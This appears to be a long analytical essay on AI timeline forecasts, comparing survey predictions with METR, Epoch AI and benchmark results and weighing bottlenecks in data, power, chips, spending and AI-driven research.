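The best record of what optimists expected comes from a survey that the website AI Digest opened in December 2024. The 421 respondents, whom it recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

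| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
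| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Most of the answers came in after that announcement, which gave those respondents an advantage.

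The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large miss on Cybench, but the revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. This counts somewhat against the common view that optimists are right about how fast AI improves on tests and sceptics are right about how fast it becomes useful. Revenue is at least some evidence of usefulness, and even a group of optimists underestimated it.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, finished third in the survey. She scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had predicted $17 billion in revenue. For 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The working-week figure reported in November is already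 near the top of that range, though METR measured it on a new suite of tasks.

She also thought that by the end of 2026 AI probably still wouldn't be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In October OpenAI released a model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometrical problem about rotating needles, in every dimension. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If those results survive scrutiny, one of the survey's most successful forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over a period of less than a year.

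### Other reasons for a low forecast

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long. A score of 19% can double twice, to 76%, but not a third time. Someone who underestimates such a score has misjudged an S-curve, and the experiments on compound growth don't show how people judge S-curves.

Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem double with each release. Its score might go from 8% to 14%, then to 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. When the score is 14%, a forecaster who expects the latest gain to repeat will predict about 20% for the next release, which scores 25%. When the score is 72%, she will predict nearly 90%, and the next release scores 84%. Whether the same method predicts too low or too high depends on how high the score already is.

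Benchmark scores may also level off below 100%. The AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and several of them argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. OpenAI has since audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who hadn't seen the tests might therefore have scored only about 84%, which would make a forecast of 88% impossible to meet honestly. But some models had seen some of the problems in training, so actual scores could exceed that limit.

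Respondents' Cybench forecasts were too low for more than one reason. Some respondents argued that the tasks looked very hard rather than extending the existing trend, which is what the bias explanation would predict. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would invite scrutiny, but that obstacle didn't appear. Both arguments lowered the forecasts, so we can't tell from the score alone which mattered more. Epoch AI had only a few dozen explanations to examine.

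Sometimes forecasters had no trend to misjudge. Cotra made her FrontierMath forecast about a week before a single announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Nobody could have extrapolated that jump from the scores published by then.

Revenue is a cleaner test of exponential growth bias because AI companies' sales were far from a ceiling. The forecasters seem to have compounded correctly. Many multiplied the starting figure by two or three, the growth they expected in a year. Part of their error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' true total in December was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that total gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents used too low a growth rate, as Cotra did for algorithms in 2020. The psychology experiments don't explain why someone would expect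 revenue to grow threefold rather than fivefold.

### The growth implied by LEAP's time-horizon forecasts

LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows more directly how experts extrapolate, because panellists forecast the same trend in two ways. They predicted how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

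The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, 8.4 months later. The doubling time that this implies is

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

If the horizon doubled every 7.1 months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each month, it would get there a year later. The median expert answered 2030.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that doubling time | Eight hours on a straight line | Group's own date for eight hours |
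|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The near-term forecast shows no obvious bias. METR had measured a doubling time of seven months over the whole period since 2019, and the median expert extended that long-run trend almost exactly, without including the acceleration since 2024.

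The superforecasters' answer of 2028 fits linear growth, which is what extreme exponential growth bias would produce. The experts' answer of 2030 is later than even linear growth from their first answer would give. In Stango and Zinman's model, a biased person expects growth to be exponential but too slow, so someone who expects 3.4 hours in December 2026 should expect eight hours in September 2027, however strong her bias. In Levy and Tasoff's model, the most biased person expects linear growth, so she should answer September 2028.

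The horizon would take until the middle of 2030 only if it grew by about 0.11 hours a month after 2026, half the monthly gain the same forecasts imply for 2026. Its doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months to nearly three years. That slowdown looks more like trend damping, or an obstacle that the experts expect to take effect from 2027.

The wording of the question could invalidate this argument. An 80% success rate on tasks of eight hours *or more* is a higher standard than an eight-hour horizon, since some of those tasks take much longer than eight hours. If the typical task takes 16 hours, constant doubling puts the milestone in April 2028 and a straight line puts it in August 2031. The experts' 2030 would then fall between the two, and exponential growth bias could explain it after all. But the institute's headline describes the milestone as eight-hour tasks, and many panellists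 probably read it that way.

The experts who predicted 3.4 hours may also not be the ones who said 2030, which could explain part of the discrepancy but not all of it. If every expert expected the horizon to grow at least as fast as a straight line, the half who forecast 3.4 hours or more would all have to expect eight hours by September 2028, and the median date couldn't be much later than that. So at least some experts must expect growth to slow sharply or have given inconsistent answers, though the medians don't show how many.

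Comparing LEAP's forecasts with the epidemic experiments also gives evidence against simple exponential growth bias. In Schonger and Sele's experiments, students misjudged quantities far more than waiting times. LEAP's experts instead forecast a quantity that matched the long-run trend, but a date far later than that trend implies.

The near-term forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from then on, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of the year, about twice what the experts predicted.

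Models may have reached the eight-hour milestone. The 50% horizon in November was reportedly about 40 hours. The 80% horizon would then be ten hours if it were a quarter as long, as on the illustrative curve used earlier, or eight hours if it were a fifth as long. In either case, models would have reached in 2026 the milestone that experts forecast for 2030. But the November figure is secondhand, and METR measured it on a different task suite from the one in LEAP's question, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong.

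### Accuracy and AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who gave AGI dates after 2030 did slightly better on questions about the next year than the rest, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If late dates came from misjudging trends, they should have done worse. They had generally forecast lower benchmark scores, which helped them where the others overshot.

The survey included very few sceptics, which weakens this evidence. Nine in ten respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who would say 2028 and people who would say 2035. We can't learn from it how well people who say 2050 or later predict next year's scores.

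The AI Futures Project's staff did well individually. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place out of 413, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo in 41st. Kokotajlo answered before the o3 announcement and came eighth among the 138 people who did so. These are only the staff who agreed to be named, and on the questions where they did worst, they had mostly expected too much progress. Still, people who base early AGI dates on measured trends can evidently forecast those trends.

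The AI Futures Project also tentatively concludes that, on a naive reading, the world seems on track for AGI in 2030, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. But respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Accurate benchmark forecasts support an AGI date only if one also knows what benchmark score amounts to AGI. According to Epoch AI, the disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, is largely about how much one can learn from benchmarks.

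The 2022 tournament points in different directions depending on the comparison. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that occurred, and they also thought AGI more likely by 2030. But across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had no significant correlation with her views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. (The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy with beliefs about catastrophe, which are not the same as AGI dates.)

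In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts, and their forecasts were less accurate. By spring 2026, however, LEAP's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts, both for eight-hour tasks and for AGI. Superforecasters may have learned from their errors, although LEAP and the tournament don't have the same participants.

One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

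## Data, compute, money and power

In their forecasts, the LEAP experts seem to assume that growth in the time horizon will slow sharply after 2026. This makes sense if AI companies are about to run short of a resource, most obviously training text, electricity, chips or money. Researchers have estimated when most of these will run short.

### Training text

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, which developers count in tokens of about three-quarters of a word each. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of text good enough to train on, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

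A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch's central estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Under the standard scaling law, the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so the need for text roughly doubles every year. A twentyfold increase takes a little over four doublings, which gives 2028. If there are really 1,000 trillion tokens, more than three times the central estimate, the text lasts less than two years longer, until about 2030.

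The usual reply is that models can produce their own training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how this works in mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model generates many problems and solutions, the developer keeps the solutions that pass a check, and the next model trains on them. Developers also build virtual environments in which a model tries actions and earns rewards. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in a similar way, mastering chess in four hours by playing against itself.

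This works best where a computer can do the checking. Generating a million verified examples of good management is much harder. Optimists expect AI to get round this by inventing a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, which would need little real-world data. That might happen, but according to Transformer it will probably take a new paradigm, so forecasters can't predict it by extending the trend.

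Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. In a 2024 study of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues argue that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text matters less. Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that filtering out bad text is probably a one-time gain, while developers may be able to keep producing new training environments, perhaps with AI's help.

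Epoch's window opened in 2026, and the time horizon has kept growing quickly. This is some evidence against an early data bottleneck, but METR's tasks are mostly the kind for which synthetic data works best. A data shortage could already be holding back other skills without affecting METR's chart.

### Electricity and chips

In a 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by then. Electricity was the tightest constraint, allowing about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, about as big a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Chip production was the next tightest, allowing about 9 × 10²⁹. Epoch treated willingness to pay as a separate question and noted that a run of this size would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

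The chip limit is 4.5 times higher than the power limit, but at the recent growth rate, the difference adds only one year of progress. The same arithmetic applies to any fixed limit on an exponential trend, so if Epoch's estimate of available power is wrong by a factor of ten, the date when power runs short moves by about a year and a half.

These limits would slow growth to the pace at which companies can build power stations and chip factories. Growth wouldn't stop, because companies will keep building them after 2030. Companies can also spread one training run across several sites, so they don't need all the power in one place.

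Local opposition to data centres is harder to extrapolate than their construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that $85 billion worth of projects had been cancelled in three years. So far the cancellations have not visibly slowed overall growth. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that the number of AI chips, presumably weighted by computing power, grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

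### Why spending can't keep multiplying

Better chips account for only part of that growth. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. To get 3.3 times as much, companies have to spend about 2.4 times as much. Suppose also that AI computing costs 1% of American GDP in 2027 and the economy grows by 3% a year:

| Year | Spending on AI computing as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% |
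| 2028 | 2.3% |
| 2029 | 5.2% |
| 2030 | 12% |
| 2031 | 27% |
| 2032 | 63% |
| 2033 | 144% |

The starting share is an illustration, but even if spending in 2027 were a tenth as large, the whole table would shift by less than three years. Spending can't exceed the whole economy, and investors would presumably stop long before it came close.

Once spending grows only as fast as GDP, computing power grows by a factor of about 1.44 a year on these assumptions, through better chips and a larger economy. Its doubling time rises from seven months to about 23 months.

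This is the best-founded of the bottlenecks because it doesn't depend on any claim about what AI can or can't learn. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by one of them, Basil Halperin, titled "Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines."

AI could postpone the limit by making the economy larger. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, though investors still fund much of their spending. The effect on the wider economy has been much smaller so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (cited by Cunningham and colleagues), nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. An economy that is 0.8% larger can't support much more AI spending. The limit would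 rise a lot if AI began to do a large share of all work, but AGI might already have arrived by then.

### Paying for longer reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a series of essays in 2025 that recent progress has been more expensive than it looks. Before OpenAI's o1, companies improved models mainly by training them on more data with more compute. Since o1, much of the improvement has come from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Companies pay for training once, however many people use the model, but they pay for the longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

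Reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason, also seems to need a lot of compute for each gain. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that raising a score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute at the time of answering, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. One reason is that a model may write thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right.

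This was possible at first because companies had done so little reinforcement learning. Suppose it takes up 1% of a model's training compute. A tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, a hundredfold increase doubles the total, and a thousandfold increase makes it 11 times as large. After the first hundredfold increase, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. The forum post on time horizons predicted this slowdown, which had not appeared by November.

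Epoch AI's price data are the best reply. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of about 50. At that median rate, something that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in about 14 months. But prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, and a cheaper model that matches an old benchmark score may be worse at other things.

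Ord's argument therefore matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. LEAP's definition includes a cost limit, so an extremely expensive AGI wouldn't count. If prices keep falling at close to the rate Epoch measured, the limit would delay LEAP's date by a year or two. The problem Ord describes with reinforcement learning could cause a longer delay, because it affects how quickly companies can improve their best models at any price.

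### How a compute slowdown would delay AGI

To estimate the effect of slower compute growth on METR's trend, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used for training. A measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute. E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments.

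In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies increase training and experiments together, and the horizon is a power of effective compute (A × C) with exponent γ, then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving compute's growth rate doubles the horizon's doubling time. More compute lets companies train larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

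They applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown.

The same rule shows what the spending limit could do to the dates calculated earlier. Suppose spending on AI computing stops outgrowing the economy in October 2029, when it reaches 10% of GDP in the example above. The horizon's doubling time would then become about 3.3 times as long:

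| Required horizon | Doubling time before the limit | Date with no slowdown | Date with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 4 months | September 2028 | September 2028 |
| One working year | 7 months | June 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 100 working years | 4 months | Late 2030 | Mid-2033 |
| 100 working years | 7 months | Spring 2034 | Mid-2044 |

So a forecaster can accept METR's trend, calculate the growth correctly and still get a date in the 2040s from a limit on spending alone, but only if she combines the slower doubling time with a very demanding standard for AGI. At the four-month rate, the same limit delays AGI by less than three years. A spending limit can produce very late dates only if AI is still far from AGI when the limit takes effect.

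The rule itself is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. The horizon rose roughly as a power of compute within each family, but it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers used their compute reduced the levelling but didn't remove it. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments are limited by compute and not by researchers, so AI that does research faster can't speed up progress in their model.

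Their starting trend also looks too slow already. A working month is about two doublings beyond the working week reported in November 2026, so models would reach it in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling.

### Whether AI research can make up for slower growth

The most important reply to all of these limits is that, if AI can do AI research, companies might discover better algorithms quickly enough to need less data, compute, money and power.

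The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

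The figure of 1.9 isn't very robust. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the view that a compute shortage will soon slow research, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the evidence Anthropic redacted included the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still have to take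 the most important part of the evidence on trust.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the resulting progress comes from the compute. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

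software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46 if effective labour doubles and compute stays the same, and by a factor of 2 if both double. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration, after allowing for the extra compute he thinks Anthropic would have added.

Tadepalli is talking about compute for experiments, so his claim doesn't contradict METR's finding that training compute wasn't responsible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs in 2024. If Tadepalli is right, AI-run research will depend on compute growth and won't easily make up for a lack of it.

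The formula also suggests that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. The Indian Express reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had said about an earlier model a few months before. With compute held constant, 12 times as much labour should make progress 3.9 times as fast. METR measured a 1.9-fold speedup, which would take only about 3.2 times as much labour. Either the employees are exaggerating, or their gains on individual tasks don't produce an equal gain in research.

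#### What a self-sustaining loop would require

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research could keep accelerating without more people or compute. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop has three steps:

1. A model that is one point better increases the laboratory's effective research effort by some percentage.
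2. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. They estimate that a 1% increase in effort has historically led to about a 1% increase in efficiency.
3. More efficient algorithms lead to a better model. The index rises by about 0.065 points for every 1% increase in efficiency.

The loop sustains itself only if each point of improvement leads to at least one more. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is about 1.

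To see how close laboratories are, researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, but the researchers think the true figure is lower because the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

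At 9%, each point leads to a bit more than half a point, which leads to a bit less than a third of a point, and so on, so the loop dies out if nothing else is added. But it still amplifies whatever progress comes from more people and compute, by a factor of about 2.3. A loop too weak for an "intelligence explosion" could therefore still double the rate of progress and halve the time left until AGI.

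The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If that is right and research inputs have only tripled each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have been more than tripling each year, the threshold is higher.

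Ramez Naam is considerably more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. He relies partly on OpenAI's records, in which agents had an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He also notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI had completed entirely on its own, although Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks.

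According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued in September, before METR's assessment, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's results now count against that, but not against another of his arguments, that AI can't yet do research alone, since human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. Noahpinion also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has been costing more and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

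#### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

Even a strong loop could run into a shortage of compute. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily a laboratory can use more of one in place of the other. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies the supply of research labour:

| Increase in research labour | Research output, elasticity 0.5 | Research output, elasticity 1 | Research output, elasticity 2 |
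|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double output, because they end up waiting for experiments to finish. Without more compute, the loop must eventually fade, although it could produce a lot of progress first. When the elasticity is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps, and the loop can sustain itself if the other steps are strong enough. Above 1, AI researchers increasingly make up for missing compute by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones.

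Nobody knows which column describes AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

The loop could stall in two other ways. AI may speed up only some kinds of research. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Some algorithmic improvements also seem to help mainly at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this is generally true of better algorithms, a laboratory that can't train larger models will gain less from each new idea. But researchers may have found ideas that work at large scales because they were looking for them, and they would have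 more reason to look for other kinds if compute stopped growing.

AI-run research has probably begun to offset some of these limits, but there is little evidence that it could replace growth in compute altogether. The laboratories' recent results all come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, well below METR's main estimate.

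### Multiplying the obstacles

Some sceptics reach low probabilities by listing everything that has to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance of each of ten steps by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
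| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
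| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Their standard is higher than most because it requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and to be deployed at scale. They expected "stunning advancements" that would fall short of this standard, and gave much higher odds of meeting it in later years.

Their answer is hard to attribute to exponential growth bias. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, has advised semiconductor companies, and worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper. He had also done well in several forecasting competitions. The paper includes an explicit projection of hardware improvements, in which they slow because transistors are approaching physical limits.

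#### How the obstacles look in late 2026

None of the ten has clearly been overcome, but some look smaller. The lowest probability, 16%, comes largely from the estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵, so one human equivalent would need at least 100,000 chips. Models now use a tiny fraction of that many chips to complete software tasks that take a person a week. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of and ten thousand times the brain's compute. The models' performance fits within that range but suggests that the true figure is towards the low end, which would make this step much more likely.

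A low figure would also make the production step easier. They thought manufacturing enough chips would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and almost impossible if it needed a billion. Computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year.

Learning speed has improved where developers can simulate a task and check the result, but not so clearly elsewhere. Robots remain an open question. Regulation may have become a larger obstacle since 2023. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and that several other laboratories supported him but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive did not. The risks of war, pandemic and depression cover the whole period to 2043, so we can learn little about them from a few years.

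#### Why the product may be too low

Multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%. The method is correct if all ten steps are necessary and each probability accounts for the earlier successes. The usual objection is that people underestimate how much one success raises the chance of the next.

Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if AI turns out to be easy and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, each step on its own has a 62.5% chance. Multiplying that chance across all ten steps gives 0.9%, but the true chance that all ten succeed is 30%, because success at one step is evidence that AI is easy and so makes success at the next more likely. Given success at every earlier step, the chance is 79% at the second step, 89% at the third, and close to 95% from then on.

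Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they used conditional probabilities throughout and assumed that chip factories and power plants would be built much faster in a world on track for AGI. They also argue that some risks get worse as AGI approaches, because other countries may feel threatened by it. So the method isn't wrong in principle. But their first five probabilities don't rise as the chain goes on, which is surprising if the same advances in AI help with all of them.

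The steps can also compensate for each other. If algorithms turn out to be far more efficient than a brain, companies don't need a massive expansion in chip production, and inefficient algorithms may be good enough if chips become very cheap. The paper allows for some of this by combining uncertainty about software needs with hardware progress in the cost estimate. Still, a forecast that requires success at every step tends to miss cases where great success at one step makes another unnecessary.

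### Obstacles with dates and obstacles without them

The limits on text, electricity, chips and spending are all measurable, and estimates suggest that AI development will reach most of them by about 2032. Forecasters can check these estimates against actual training runs and spending.

Researchers could also measure how well AI labour substitutes for compute, though nobody has done so reliably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. Only AI companies can do this at the frontier, and they may not want to publish the results.

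Other obstacles could plausibly delay AGI, but it isn't clear for how long. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, suggests that automating AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI can't get good at solving problems without a source of such problems to learn from. He has a "sneaking suspicion" that the only such source is slow, expensive interaction with the real world. If he is right, AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming while other skills take years of deployment to develop. But it isn't clear how many years, or whether good simulations would be enough. It is also unclear how much delay to expect if AI lacks research taste or if politics gets in the way.

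The dated obstacles suggest that the inputs to AI will grow more slowly after about 2030. How much this delays AGI depends mostly on how far away it still is by then, so the obstacles alone don't support a forecast of 2050. A forecaster who expects a long delay must also think that several more years of rapid progress on measurable tasks will leave AI well short of what skilled people can do.

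## Whether benchmark gains carry over to new tasks and real work

Sceptics who expect that shortfall say that benchmark scores and time horizons measure skills a model already has, while most jobs also require learning new ones. The range of tasks a model can do could double every few months without the model getting any better at learning new ones.

Two abilities are at issue: generalisation, which is performing well on tasks unlike those in training, and continual learning, which is acquiring lasting new skills from experience after training has ended. A new accountant needs both in her first month, because she has to make sense of an unfamiliar filing system and remember it the following week. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once a company releases the model, so whatever it works out during a task is lost unless software saves it as text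 and adds it to the model's later input.

### Building in skills one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel infers from AI companies' spending that models learn poorly. The companies pay a chain of suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

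Patel accepts that it's more efficient to teach a common skill, such as using a browser, once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. But nobody is going to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human assistant would need only a few corrections.

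A commenter on the essay, defending the scenario in *AI 2027*, suggested treating the whole population of AI copies as the learner. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If 10,000 copies do the job and send back what happened, they gather that experience in a tenth of the time a person would take to learn it. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for learning to win wars, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It should work well for tax returns, and how well it works for research on macrophages depends on how similar laboratories are. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much ordinary work repeats from one workplace to another, and neither side offers a measurement of that.

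Patel thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years, and he expects AGI within a decade or two, by about 2035 to 2045. Although he is prominent among those who see continual learning as an obstacle, he expects AGI earlier than LEAP's median expert does.

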